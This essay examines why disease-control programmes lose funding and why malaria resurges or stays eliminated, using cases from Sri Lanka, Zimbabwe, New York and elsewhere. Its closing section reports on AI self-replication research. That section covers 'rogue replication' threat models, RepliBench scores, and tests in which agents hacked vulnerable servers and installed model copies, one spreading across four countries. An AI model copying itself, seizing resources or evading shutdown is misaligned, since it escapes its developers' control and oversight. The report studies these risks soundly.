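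By 1969, the share of blood slides with parasites in Thailand had fallen to 1.7%. Foreign donors phased out their malaria aid in 1970 because the figures looked good. Within six years the share had risen to 8.0%. Some of that rise may reflect more selective testing, and Thailand was also struggling to find cases among people who moved in and out of malarious areas.

In Swaziland (now Eswatini), malaria declined so far in the 1950s that people no longer saw it as a public health problem. Funding for the WHO-supported programme fell, and its staff shrank from 36 to seven by the end of the 1960s. Epidemics with thousands of cases followed. Sugar estates made the epidemics worse by bringing in workers from Mozambique, many of them possibly infected, and by irrigating land where mosquitoes could then breed.

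Donors also leave for reasons other than success. USAID ended a malaria project in Zanzibar in the 1980s with about $1 million unspent, because people thought it had failed. On Pemba, one of the two main islands, the share of people infected rose from 23.2% in 1989 to over 60% in 1994. In Indonesia, American help ended during political upheaval in the early 1960s. The country's DDT programme had protected 17 million people. After it shrank, cases rose from under 6,000 in 1963 to 346,000 in 1973.

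Attention can also lapse while money is still available. In Mauritius, officials stopped regular testing and scaled back mosquito control after the country was certified malaria-free, and malaria returned after a natural disaster. Cohen and colleagues found explicit evidence in "several" resurgences that donors had moved money because of success, but the reasons weren't always clear. Success is therefore a well-documented reason for programmes to lose support, but nobody knows how common it is compared with politics, war or expired grants.

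### The case for moving the money

The Kenyan district could have kept spraying only by closing every other health service it ran, which would have been a terrible decision even though malaria came back. Sri Lanka faced a weaker form of the same choice when malaria control took as much as two-thirds of its public health budget.

Donors today also have to choose between keeping malaria rare in one country and buying nets for children in Nigeria. WHO estimates that malaria killed 579,000 people in its African region in 2024, three-quarters of them children under five. Nigeria accounted for 31.9% of these deaths, or about 185,000. The world spent $3.9 billion on malaria that year, 42% of what WHO's targets required.

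The Global Fund, the largest international channel for malaria money, now largely accepts this reasoning. In allAfrica's *Climate Change and Funding Cuts Threaten Malaria Targets* (2026), Jaishree Raman, who heads a malaria research laboratory at South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases, reports that the Fund's country allocations for 2026 to 2028 are on average 18% lower than the previous ones. She writes that the Fund now puts measures proven to protect the people at highest risk first and no longer prioritises elimination.

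Decisions about moving money out of a control programme should count the deaths that would occur if the programme stopped, but people who argue for the move often compare the deaths each disease causes now. Even with the right comparison, moving the money is sometimes justified. Suppose $10 million a year keeps malaria low in a country where it would otherwise kill 1,000 people a year. The programme prevents one death for every $10,000. If bed nets elsewhere prevent one for every $5,000, moving the money would save 2,000 people a year and lose 1,000. If malaria would otherwise kill 4,000 people a year, the programme should keep its budget.

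The answer therefore depends on how bad malaria would become, which officials rarely know, and on how long that would take. Resurgence can take years, so a donor that moves its money sees the lives saved by the new nets and hardly any of the losses in the first few years. A three-year grant may end before the losses exceed the lives saved. Restarting control also costs more than continuing it, because teams and stores have to be rebuilt.

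Separate disease programmes are also fairly criticised as wasteful. A malaria worker who visits every house to ask about fever could vaccinate the children there too. Programmes for malaria, yaws and tuberculosis may each need a vehicle, a laboratory and a manager, which are idle for much of the year once the disease is rare.

### Merging programmes into general health services

The usual remedy for this waste is to give the work to ordinary clinics. India did this with malaria in the 1960s and many countries did it with yaws, but the clinics were often not ready. They would probably have been short of staff and money under any arrangement, so these failures don't show that handing over the work is wrong in principle.

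Few controlled studies compare integrated health services with separate ones. In a 2011 Cochrane review, Lilian Dudley and Paul Garner examined nine. They found some evidence that adding a service to an existing one increased its use, but no evidence that fuller integration improved health. The review didn't cover diseases close to elimination, where the main task is to find rare cases, so it is only a rough guide here.

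The search for yaws in Bankim, Cameroon, supports a limited case for merging disease programmes. Staff who combined the search with events about another skin disease found far more yaws cases than clinics did. Both searches needed the same skill and the same trip, and staff still travelled to the patients. When a merger replaces outreach with a clinic, patients have to travel to the staff instead.

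Cohen and colleagues point to childhood vaccination as the best model. Many countries keep vaccinating nearly all children against diphtheria and measles although few parents have seen either disease. Children are vaccinated at set ages, so the number of clinics, nurses and doses doesn't shrink when cases do. Some parents still stop bringing their children and politicians lose interest as cases fall, but vaccination has held up better than spraying has.

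WHO reports that by October 2025, 24 countries had added malaria vaccines to their routine childhood immunisation programmes. Looking for cases has no such built-in schedule, but a government could create one by requiring a fixed number of blood tests each year, regardless of how many cases they find. The old eradication plan set a minimum examination rate of this type, but many countries dropped it along with the plan.

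When budgets are merged, money for one disease can also disappear without anyone noticing. A protected budget line guards against that, as does a small specialist team that checks laboratories and investigates outbreaks. Tuberculosis control in the United States lost much of this protection in 1972, when the federal government stopped earmarking grants for it and let states and cities decide how much to spend.

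### Tuberculosis in New York City

Tuberculosis is a bacterial disease, usually of the lungs, that spreads through the air. As with yaws, most infections are latent, so the disease has a large hidden reservoir. Curing an active case takes many months and several drugs. Patients usually feel better within weeks, and if they stop treatment then, the bacteria that survive are often those best able to resist the drugs.

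By the 1960s these drugs had made long hospital stays unnecessary. New York planned to close its tuberculosis beds and use the savings for outpatient clinics. It closed the beds, but much of the promised money never reached the clinics, and the city's fiscal crisis of 1975 brought further cuts. As with the malaria plan, the expensive measure ended before its replacement was working.

New tuberculosis cases in New York City fell to 1,307 in 1978, then rose to 3,811 in 1992. They doubled on average about every nine years, so no single year looked like an emergency until late in the epidemic. Two doctors, Karen Brudney and Jay Dobkin, found that of 178 patients admitted to Harlem Hospital in 1988 and sent home on tuberculosis treatment, 89% failed to complete it. In April 1991 Thomas Frieden and colleagues tested bacteria from patients across the city. A third of the patients had bacteria resistant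 to at least one drug, and 19% had bacteria resistant to both isoniazid and rifampin, the two most important drugs.

HIV and crowded homeless shelters also contributed to the rise in cases. HIV damages the immune system and makes a latent tuberculosis infection far more likely to become active, and the bacteria spread easily in the shelters. Cases began to rise before doctors had recognised AIDS, which suggests the cuts were responsible, but HIV was already spreading unnoticed in the city and may have caused some of the early cases.

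The recovery is stronger evidence that services mattered. From 1992 health workers watched many more patients swallow their pills, and hospitals and shelters did more to stop patients infecting others. Cases fell by 21% in two years, to 2,995 in 1994, even though HIV was still common.

The journalist Laurie Garrett popularised the usual comparison, which sets about $200 million in savings against more than $1 billion to regain control. On those figures, the cuts could be expected to lose money if they had more than a one-in-five chance of causing the epidemic. If HIV and homelessness would have caused half of the cost anyway, that threshold rises to two in five. Both thresholds leave out the deaths and the delay between the savings and the later spending. Leaving out the delay makes the cuts look worse than they were.

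In 2006, Nicholas Freudenberg and colleagues made a much broader estimate, comparing $10 billion saved during the city's fiscal crisis with more than $50 billion spent on tuberculosis, HIV and homicide. This comparison is weaker because many other things drove HIV and homicide. The narrower estimate is also rough, but it is among the clearest that count both the savings and the later costs. The city may have made the cuts partly because it kept the savings, while hospitals and the state and federal governments shared the later costs.

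### Zimbabwe after the aid cuts

Southern Africa is now going through a much faster withdrawal. The United States provided 37% of the world's malaria funding between 2010 and 2024, according to WHO, and about $1.4 billion in 2024. In early 2025 it suspended foreign aid and then cancelled many health projects. The case estimates in WHO's latest malaria report end in 2024, just before the cuts. Cases were already rising, from 273 million worldwide in 2023 to 282 million in 2024. The number of people protected by spraying had also fallen, from 118 million in 2014 to 48 million in 2024. Mozambique protected 5.5 million fewer people in 2024 than in 2023, and Zambia 4.8 million fewer.

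Zimbabwe has the most striking figures since then. Its largest malaria programme, funded by USAID, began in 2015 and was due to run until 2026, but the 2025 cuts ended it early. Save the Children's *Aid cuts threaten Zimbabwe's malaria gains, with cases and deaths surging* (2026) gives the health ministry's counts for the first 15 weeks of each year.

| First 15 weeks of | Cases | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 cases |
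|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 17,539 | 34 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 36,421 | 85 | 2.3 |
| 2026 | 65,399 | 174 | 2.7 |

Save the Children, which helped run the programme, says closing it led to shortages of nets, late mosquito control and weaker surveillance. It also mentions heavy rain. Cases nearly quadrupled in two years, and the simplest reading is that the cuts caused most of the increase.

There is good reason to doubt that reading, because the first year in the table had unusually few cases. WHO estimates that Zimbabwe's cases fell by 76.6%, or 487,000, between 2023 and 2024, which implies about 636,000 cases in 2023 and 149,000 in 2024. A programme that had been running since 2015 is unlikely to have caused such a sudden drop by itself. Southern Africa also had a severe drought in early 2024, which would have dried up many mosquito breeding sites.

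If the first 15 weeks make up the same share of the year's cases in 2026 as in 2024, Zimbabwe will have about 555,000 cases in 2026. That is below the estimate for 2023, when the American programme was fully operating. The projection is crude, and weaker surveillance in 2026 would make it too low. Even so, a large part of the increase may be a return to normal after an unusually dry year.

The timing also counts against the cuts as the main cause of the first doubling. Aid was suspended in late January 2025, but Zimbabwe's teams normally spray before the rains, towards the end of the previous year, so the insecticide was already on the walls and the nets were already on the beds. Only one or two rounds of malaria transmission could have occurred between the suspension and mid-April. The cuts are a much more plausible cause of the second doubling, in 2026, which followed a full year without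 the programme.

### Separating the cuts from the rain

But 2026 was also very wet. Raman reports that La Niña, a periodic cooling of the tropical Pacific that often brings heavy rain to southern Africa, caused severe floods early in the year. In Mozambique, cases in the first six weeks were 55% higher than a year earlier.

Neighbouring South Africa pays for almost all of its own malaria programme, but cases rose there too after the floods, which suggests that rain can increase malaria even without a cut in aid. Health workers were still spraying houses near Bushbuckridge in June, according to Arab News' *As climate shifts, malaria gains ground in southern Africa* (2026).

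The US President's Malaria Initiative didn't support Botswana or Namibia. In Botswana, reported malaria cases rose from roughly 200 to more than 2,000 in early 2025, according to Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. That was the first wet season after the drought, so the rise resembles Zimbabwe's, but it happened without the loss of a large American malaria programme.

Namibia had 122,612 confirmed malaria cases and 122 deaths in the first eight months of 2026 (Herriman, 2026, *Namibia reports 122,612 confirmed malaria cases*). That is a high number of cases for a country of about three million people. But 19% of the infections were imported, presumably mostly from neighbouring countries, some of which lost American money. Namibia kept its own budget, but cuts next door could still have affected it, so it is an imperfect comparison.

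Malawi relied heavily on American malaria aid, but its cases fell. allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026) reports about 2.4 million cases for the first half of 2025 and 1.8 million for the same period of 2026. The article appeared on 24 June, so the second figure may be missing some late reports, but probably not enough to explain a 25% fall. The malaria programme's manager credits the insecticide-treated nets distributed nationwide in 2024 and 2025 and public awareness campaigns. Manufacturers shipped 13 million nets to Malawi in 2024.

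Those nets were largely paid for and on their way before the aid stopped. Countries usually replace nets every three years, so Malawi may not see the full effect of a missed campaign until 2027 or 2028. Malawi could follow Madagascar, which distributed nets in 2021 and didn't replace them until late 2024, after they had worn out. WHO estimates that Madagascar's cases rose by 1.9 million in 2024, though bad weather and better detection also contributed. Malawi's decline is therefore good evidence that nets work, but weak evidence that the country can do without the money.

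Three details from Zimbabwe are easier to explain by the funding cuts than by the rain. The share of patients who died rose each year, which could mean that people were getting treatment later or that clinics were recording fewer mild cases. But there were only 34 deaths in 2024, so part of the rise could be chance. Jena reports in *Mash West battles malaria surge* that malaria in Mashonaland West province was still unusually high in the cool, dry winter. Save the Children, a partner in the programme, describes shortages and delays that it saw, although it has an interest in seeing the funding restored.

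Informal gold mining has made malaria worse in eastern Zimbabwe. The miners leave open pits that fill with stagnant water, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe's Gold Rush Adds Fuel to a Deadly Surge in Malaria* (2026), as gem miners did in Sri Lanka in the 1960s. The pits can hold water long after the rains, which could also explain some of the winter cases.

Rain after a drought probably explains most of the rise in 2025, and the cuts probably added substantially to the rise in 2026, though nobody can yet say how much. National totals can't separate the effect of the rain from that of the cuts. The best test would compare the districts that the American programme served with similar districts that it didn't, before and after it closed.

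### What the money did next

Some of the damage was smaller than many people feared. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Despite Funding Cuts, Global Fund Sustains Progress Against HIV, TB And Malaria* that in 2025 countries with Global Fund support sustained tuberculosis treatment and put over a million more people on HIV drugs. In *Global Fund Report Shows Countries Fought to Protect Essential Health Services* (2026), the Global Fund credits countries and communities with protecting essential services, though it was describing its own results. Surveys and case investigation are much easier to cut quietly than treatment, because patients notice at once when treatment stops.

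New money has begun to appear now that cases are high. Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a malaria agreement with China in 2026, according to NewsDay's *Zimbabwe, China strengthen malaria fight*. In December International Health Policies' *IHP news 909* (2026) mentioned new malaria funding for the Global Fund or the vaccine alliance Gavi from technology philanthropists and GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities. Its editor, Kristof Decoster, objected that health leaders were welcoming this money without asking what it means to depend on a few very rich donors. His objection is political, but the history of malaria control gives it some practical weight, since programmes with one or two large funders have often collapsed when a funder changed its mind.

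The cuts have also made their effects harder to measure. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) reports that the cuts weakened routine surveillance and forced countries to cancel or postpone most planned malaria surveys. WHO also couldn't tell which countries were due to receive $813 million of American malaria aid, because the United States didn't publish its usual country plans for 2024.

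## Places where the disease stayed away

Most countries that have eliminated malaria have kept it out for decades, although their governments also had reasons to cut the budget once cases were rare. The review of 75 resurgences couldn't explain why, because it covered only places where malaria came back. Its lead author, Justin Cohen, then worked with the epidemiologist David Smith and others on a comparison with places where it hadn't.

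### Four resurgences in fifty

In *A sticky situation*, Smith, Cohen and colleagues (2013) began with a list of 131 national attempts to eliminate malaria, 32 of them still under way. They checked the other 99 against the review.

| Result of the programme | Programmes | Later resurgence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated malaria | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| Did not eliminate malaria | 49 | 36 | 73% |

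Two of the four countries that relapsed have since eliminated malaria again. The other 46 countries had no resurgence, although travellers kept bringing the parasite in. Most still had mosquitoes that could spread it, and few were doing much to control them.

The 8% is the risk for countries that had already reached zero. A country where malaria nearly disappeared and then resurged, as in Sri Lanka after 1963, counts as a failure. The review also left out brief outbreaks, including those in Trinidad and Jamaica. *Should chemoprophylaxis be a main strategy for preventing re-introduction of malaria* also lists returns of malaria in the Bahamas, eastern Europe and the Korean peninsula, and local transmission in Greece and Turkey. Countries that have eliminated malaria still have outbreaks, but the disease rarely becomes established there again.

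Smith and colleagues also estimated how easily malaria spreads in these countries. Thirty of them had recorded 249,250 imported cases and 4,993 local ones, or about 0.02 local cases per imported case. If each case causes Rc others on average, an imported case leads to Rc + Rc² + Rc³ + … = Rc / (1 − Rc) local cases, so Rc is also about 0.02. Smith and colleagues calculated Rc for each country and year and found an average of 0.04. About 85% of the estimates were below 0.01, and a few large outbreaks raised the average.

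R0 must once have been above 1 in all these countries for malaria to have persisted. Smith and colleagues conclude that transmission has fallen at least 50-fold, which matches the pooled estimate of 0.02. An average of 0.04 implies a fall of at least 25-fold. The true decline may be larger because health services miss many imported cases.

### Development and treatment

The countries that succeeded were richer. Their average income per person was $7,598 when they eliminated malaria, compared with $2,069 in the countries that failed, and they had three times as many doctors per person. They also started with less malaria. In 1900, about 20% of their people carried the parasite, compared with 33% in the others.

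Development can lower malaria's R0 without relying on a malaria budget. Window screens and closed eaves keep mosquitoes out of bedrooms, and drainage and paving remove the pools where they breed. In the United States, farm machinery replaced sharecroppers, who moved away from the areas with the most malaria.

Income doesn't fully explain which countries stayed free of malaria. Fourteen did so although they were poorer than South Korea, the poorest of the four that relapsed, with an income of $3,570 per person. Once Smith and colleagues allowed for whether a programme had eliminated malaria, they found no significant link between income and resurgence. That result is weak evidence against wealth as an explanation, because there were only four relapses to analyse and income narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

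They suggest that treatment also becomes more effective after elimination. A person without immunity usually develops a fever around the tenth day of a falciparum infection, but the forms of the parasite that infect mosquitoes take about 12 days to mature. A patient who takes effective drugs promptly may therefore infect very few mosquitoes, while an untreated patient can infect them on and off for six to eight months.

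Where malaria is common, many infected adults have some immunity, so they don't feel ill or seek treatment. Suppose R0 is 3 and a promptly treated infection causes only 5% as many new infections as an untreated one. If 30% of infections get prompt treatment, Rc is about 2.1 and malaria persists. Once immunity has faded, most infected people fall ill. If 90% then get prompt treatment, Rc is about 0.44 and an imported infection soon dies out. The same district, with the same mosquitoes, could have persistent malaria or none, depending on its recent history. Smith and colleagues call this "stickiness".

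This effect has limits. With 90% treated, Rc stays below 1 only if R0 is less than about 7, and parts of Africa have far more intense transmission than that. Spraying or other control must also continue until immunity has faded, and nobody knows how long that takes. *Population-level effects of clinical immunity to malaria*, which analyses a similar model, warns that relying on this effect is risky because an outbreak among people without immunity could cause more illness.

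Sri Lanka's resurgence is a problem for the theory, because malaria surged there even though many people had little immunity and chloroquine was free. One reason may be that nearly all the infections were vivax malaria. The forms of the vivax parasite that infect mosquitoes mature much faster than those of falciparum, so patients can pass it on before they get treatment. They can also pass it on again if they relapse.

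### Why zero is safer than seventeen

A country's last infections tend to be in remote places, where malaria spreads easily and clinics are far away, while imported infections mostly arrive in cities. Smith and colleagues compared a map of malaria transmission with a map of travel times. In more than half of the countries where malaria was still present, average Rc in areas over four hours from a large town was more than 100 times that in urban areas.

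This helps explain why near-elimination is so unstable. Ten infected travellers in a city where Rc is 0.04 would cause fewer than one local case on average. Ten infected villagers in a forest where Rc is 2 would cause 20, and those would cause 40. Sri Lanka recorded only 17 cases in 1963, but some of its remaining infections were in jungle settlements. Eliminating the last infections would have achieved much more than the small delay that the growth formula predicts from starting with fewer.

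People who make short trips across a land border are more likely to carry malaria parasites from one rural area to another than people who fly between capitals. When neighbouring countries also eliminate malaria, fewer infected people arrive, and the risk of resurgence falls in all of these countries.

This evidence does not prove that eliminating malaria caused the stability, because countries with good roads, clinics and civil services are better able both to eliminate the disease and to keep it out. Smith and colleagues accept that the explanation probably differs between countries.

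### Taiwan and Mauritius

Taiwan had more than a million malaria cases a year in the early 1950s, in a population of about eight million. Teams sprayed houses with DDT from 1952, and WHO certified the island malaria-free in 1965. *Anopheles minimus*, its main malaria mosquito, still lives in parts of the south and east, and travellers bring in malaria, but local infections have been rare and isolated. Taiwan kept looking for cases after it stopped general spraying, but it also became rich, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to surveillance.

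Mauritius ended local transmission in 1969 and then scaled back testing and mosquito control. In 1975 a cyclone damaged houses and left standing water, and workers came from countries with malaria to help rebuild. Malaria returned and peaked at more than 600 cases in 1982, which was serious for an island of about a million people but far below the old level. A second campaign ended local transmission in 1998.

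In 2011 Allison Tatarsky and colleagues estimated that Mauritius had spent $4.43 per person a year on its second malaria campaign, between 1982 and 1988, and was spending $2.06 on keeping the disease out. About a third of the $2.06 went on screening arriving passengers. Using a model, they estimated that screening found 14% of imported infections and reduced the yearly risk of local transmission by only about 2%.

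### Receptivity and vulnerability

Malaria programmes judge how much vigilance a place needs by its receptivity and vulnerability. Receptivity is how easily local mosquitoes could spread malaria if the parasite arrived, and vulnerability is how often infected people or mosquitoes arrive. A city with many infected travellers and no suitable mosquitoes is vulnerable but not receptive, while a remote wetland full of mosquitoes may be the reverse.

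The more receptive a place is to transmission, the better its response has to be. The table uses the same assumption as before, that a promptly treated case causes 5% as many new infections as an untreated one.

| New infections per untreated case | Share of cases that must get prompt treatment to keep Rc below 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 8 | 92% |

Sri Lanka's epidemic grew in 1968 as if each case caused about 2.5 others. Stopping it would have required prompt treatment of at least 63% of cases, and probably more, since clinics were already treating some patients.

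Vulnerability determines how soon a weak response leads to a lasting outbreak. Suppose each untreated case causes two others, but only 40% of cases get prompt treatment. Rc is then 1.24, and in the simple model used earlier, each imported case has about a one-in-five chance of starting a lasting outbreak. With one imported case every five years, a country could go 25 years before such an outbreak began. With ten a year, one would begin about twice a year. A neglected programme can therefore look safe for decades where few cases are imported.

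Sri Lanka is still receptive to malaria because *Anopheles culicifacies* is common in the old malaria areas, and vulnerable because it has about 50 imported cases a year. From 2013 to the end of 2022, travellers brought in 212 infections from Africa and 152 from India, according to *A malaria death due to an imported Plasmodium falciparum infection*.

The country's receptivity may also be rising. In December 2016 staff found *Anopheles stephensi*, which carries malaria in Indian cities and resists insecticides, in Mannar in the north-west. It later turned up in five other places. The species is especially worrying because most infected travellers go to towns, where malaria has had trouble spreading. Staff stocked its breeding sites with fish that eat mosquito larvae, and by 2022 they no longer found it in four of the six places.

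### Sri Lanka's system since 2012

Sri Lanka kept its national Anti Malaria Campaign after eliminating the disease. Premaratne, Wickremasinghe and colleagues (2019), in *Technical and operational underpinnings of malaria elimination from Sri Lanka*, report that the number of blood slides examined each year stayed at 4 to 5% of the population as cases fell towards zero. In 2016, when WHO certified the country malaria-free, staff examined 1,072,396 slides, equal to 5.1% of the population.

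The 5% figure overstates the search for malaria, because nearly 40% of the slides come from blood donors, whom the campaign tests at the request of the National Blood Bank. Without them, the rate is about 3%. No donor's slide was positive between 2012 and 2019. In 2021, a patient caught malaria from a transfusion because the routine test had missed an infection in the donor, who had done military service in Africa.

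Doctors are supposed to test anyone with a fever who has been to a malarious country, and anyone whose fever lasts more than seven days or has no other obvious cause. The campaign also tests groups such as soldiers returning from UN missions, gem traders, fishermen, pilgrims and refugees. Wisden and colleagues mention asylum seekers, undocumented residents and foreigners working on tourist visas as people who are harder to reach. Giving malaria drugs to all such migrants without testing would be expensive and could stigmatise them.

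When a laboratory confirms a case, it notifies the Anti Malaria Campaign within 24 hours, and staff begin to investigate within 48. Premaratne and colleagues give 72 hours as the limit for starting the response, while the campaign's *National Strategic Plan for Prevention of Re-establishment of malaria in Sri Lanka* for 2023 to 2027 allows five days. Staff test the patient's travelling companions and everyone living within about a kilometre. They test the neighbours again a few weeks later, when anyone infected by mosquitoes that had bitten the patient would have parasites in the blood.

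Patients take their drugs in hospital under supervision. Staff check their blood for six weeks, or for a year after vivax malaria, which can relapse.

The campaign monitors mosquitoes too. Premaratne and colleagues report that teams regularly visited more than 50 sites during the elimination years. Teams also look for mosquitoes around each patient's home to find out whether the disease is likely to spread there and whether to spray.

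Travellers to countries with malaria can get free preventive drugs, for up to six months according to Cousins. The drugs stop some infections from reaching the island, but providing them depends on knowing who is about to travel. *Characterization of imported malaria, the largest threat to sustained malaria elimination* points out that health workers may not recognise a high-risk group until one of its members falls ill.

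### One local case in eleven years

Sri Lanka recorded 532 imported cases from 2013 to 2023, according to *An epidemiological analysis of severe imported malaria infections in Sri Lanka* (Seneviratne, Fernando and colleagues, 2024). Apart from the transfusion case, only one person caught malaria inside the country, in 2018, from an imported case. That gives an Rc of about 0.002. One event is too few for a precise estimate, but Rc was probably below about 0.01, as in most malaria-free countries.

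The 2018 infection showed that testing on arrival can miss malaria. *The first introduced malaria case reported from Sri Lanka after elimination* explains that many foreign workers test negative on arrival because their parasites are dormant or too few to see, and fall ill later. It suggests considering treatment for whole groups of such workers where mosquitoes could easily spread malaria. It also describes routine mosquito monitoring as important in managing the episode.

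Xinhua's *Sri Lanka marks decade as malaria-free country* (2026) reports that WHO's regional committee recognised the country in September for keeping its malaria-free status for ten years. A country can keep that status despite an occasional local infection from an imported case, as Sri Lanka did in 2018.

### What each kind of testing found

Gunasekera, Premaratne and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative analysis of the outcome of malaria case surveillance strategies*, counted how many slides the campaign examined for each case it found between 2017 and 2019, excluding blood donors. They split active detection into reactive testing around a known case and proactive testing of high-risk groups.

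| Method | Slides | Cases found | Cases per 100,000 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 939,880 | 151 | 16.1 |
| Reactive | 35,842 | 4 | 11.2 |
| Proactive | 1,099,378 | 3 | 0.3 |

Passive detection found 96% of the malaria cases in Sri Lanka. Clinics there are far better at finding malaria than clinics in Cameroon were at finding yaws, because most malaria patients in Sri Lanka feel very ill and live near a clinic.

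The more detailed figures for 2019 show why active detection found so little. Staff tested 372 travelling companions of known patients and found three cases, or 806 per 100,000 slides. They found three more among 6,688 other travellers, and none among 21,876 neighbours of patients or 343,900 residents of formerly malarious or high-risk areas.

Gunasekera and colleagues conclude that routinely testing people merely because of where they live may be wasteful, but they think such testing is worthwhile after a local case in an area where malaria could spread.

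It would be unwise to stop testing residents altogether, because negative results are useful from places where malaria could be spreading unseen. But 343,900 tests are far more than that purpose requires. If one person in 10,000 were infected, about 30,000 tests of randomly chosen people would have a 95% chance of finding at least one infection, assuming the test never missed one. The choice of villages probably matters more than the number of slides, as it did in the 1960s.

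### Diagnoses that come too late

Relying on clinics to detect malaria works only if doctors consider it as a diagnosis. Seneviratne and colleagues compared 29 patients who developed severe falciparum malaria with 165 who didn't. Half of each group saw a doctor within a day of falling ill, but the median time from that visit to a diagnosis was four days for the severe cases and one day for the others.

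One malaria patient in Sri Lanka in 2023 was a seaman who had just returned from eight months around Africa. The first two doctors he saw treated him for a viral fever, and the third suspected dengue, which is common there. By the time a hospital doctor asked about his travels, he was in shock. He recovered in intensive care, but another patient had died in April, the country's first malaria death since 2007.

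A four-day delay also gives the parasite time to produce the forms that infect mosquitoes. However, 63% of the severe cases were in Western Province, which includes Colombo and historically had little malaria. The same delay would be more dangerous in the dry zone, so Sri Lanka's success may be partly due to where its travellers live.

The campaign sends doctors reminders to ask about travel. It aims to detect 90% of cases within five days of a patient's first contact with the health service and reported meeting this target in 2022, though five days is rather slow for a place with many malaria mosquitoes.

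### The cost of keeping malaria out

*Malaria elimination does not cost more than malaria control* compares the campaign's spending in 1980–89 with that in 2002–10. Both periods began with similar numbers of cases (47,961 in 1980 and 41,411 in 2002), and annual spending in both was between $21 million and $45 million in 2010 dollars. But malaria rose to nearly 700,000 cases in the first period and almost disappeared in the second.

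Insecticides, tests and drugs took 85% of the budget in 1989, whereas 77% went on staff, management and technical advice in 2010. The study mainly credits better management, the Global Fund's strict monitoring and rules that let the campaign hire people when needed. This is plausible, but the study relies partly on the judgement of people familiar with the programme. It also compares only two periods, which differed in drugs, bed nets and international interest in malaria.

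The cost per case rose from at most $500 in the 1980s to between $40,000 and $52,000 by the end of the second period, although the total cost hadn't risen.

These figures end before elimination, so they don't include the cost of staying malaria-free. The Global Fund's last grant ended in 2021, and the government now pays. Under the campaign's plan, the regional malaria offices get roughly the same amount for 2023 as they spent in 2022, and then 5% more each year. Inflation was around 60% at the start of 2023, so the plan began with a cut in real terms. Experienced staff are also retiring, and regional malaria officers now work on dengue as well.

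### How little would be enough

No country seems to have varied its surveillance deliberately to find the minimum safe level, so the evidence is indirect. In Sri Lanka, tests on patients and travellers found all 53 of the 2019 cases. These tests used about 359,000 slides, fewer than 2 for every 100 people in the country. A programme limited to these tests would have found the same cases, but it might have been slow to notice malaria spreading in a village with poor access to a clinic.

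Covid-19 forced Sri Lanka to reduce malaria testing. Mendis, Fernando and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing the re-establishment of malaria during the COVID-19 pandemic in Sri Lanka*, report that the country's malaria campaign examined 383,922 slides in 2020, compared with an average of about 691,700 in the three years before. Mosquito surveys fell from 2,039 to 1,184, but there was no local transmission.

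Sri Lanka roughly halved its testing during the pandemic, but imported cases also fell, from about 53 a year to 30, so the campaign still examined roughly 13,000 slides for each one. Quarantine also made infected travellers much easier to find. Staff found ten of the 30 cases by testing people in advance, most of them in quarantine centres. Sri Lanka's experience is therefore weak evidence that halving testing is safe.

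The United States has largely kept malaria away with much less active work. Infection Control Today quotes Andrew Tatem, one of Smith's co-authors, as saying that the country imports about 1,500 cases a year and has had very few local outbreaks, although it has suitable mosquitoes and no active malaria control. Its health system does detect cases well. Poor countries with more mosquitoes can't safely copy this approach, and events elsewhere can make a country more vulnerable, as happened to Iran when malaria surged in Pakistan.

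The evidence therefore doesn't support 5%, or any other testing rate, as a universal minimum. It better supports making sure that doctors still suspect malaria in feverish travellers, that laboratories can still recognise it, and that a team can still reach a patient's home within days and find out whether mosquitoes there could spread it. Most of this costs nearly the same whether there are five imported cases a year or fifty.

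These abilities are also hard to maintain without practice. In 2019 Sri Lanka's microscopists examined about 13,700 slides for every infection they found, excluding blood donors. Supervisors check every positive slide and 5% of the negative ones. The campaign also plans to simulate an outbreak every year to test its response, but it did not hold a simulation in 2022.

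## Self-replicating software and AI: how far the comparison holds

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another, so it can spread much as an infection does. Some researchers worry that AI systems will soon do the same. An AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and the software that runs it. If a model could break into a computer and install a working copy of itself, and that copy could do the same to another computer, its developer could no longer switch it off. If security teams removed nearly all the copies and then turned to other work, the few that remained could spread again.

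In 2024 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, described a version of this threat as "rogue replication". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) summarises it as AI agents (models that act on computers by themselves) acquiring resources and evading shutdown. AI companies have nevertheless given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy once listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version doesn't. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays releases.

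Nobody has yet had to suppress a population of self-copying AI systems. Anthropic's researchers wrote in October 2026, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). The evidence therefore comes from laboratory tests and ordinary malicious software.

### What tests of AI self-replication show

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, setting the model up on new computers and keeping it running there. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 task types. That standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would meet it. RepliBench also didn't test the steps in sequence. On the institute's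 replication tests, models' success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

Air and colleagues tested the steps together by telling an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working AI model on it. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Newer models have come out since, so the current rate is probably higher.

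*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The Claude runs don't meet this definition, because Claude had no access to its own weights and installed a different model. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that anyone can download, does meet it, having copied itself in 33% of the runs where it didn't refuse. In one demonstration, after a single instruction, it spread from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes.

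But the servers had no defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find them. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines on the internet is probably the main obstacle to spread outside the laboratory.

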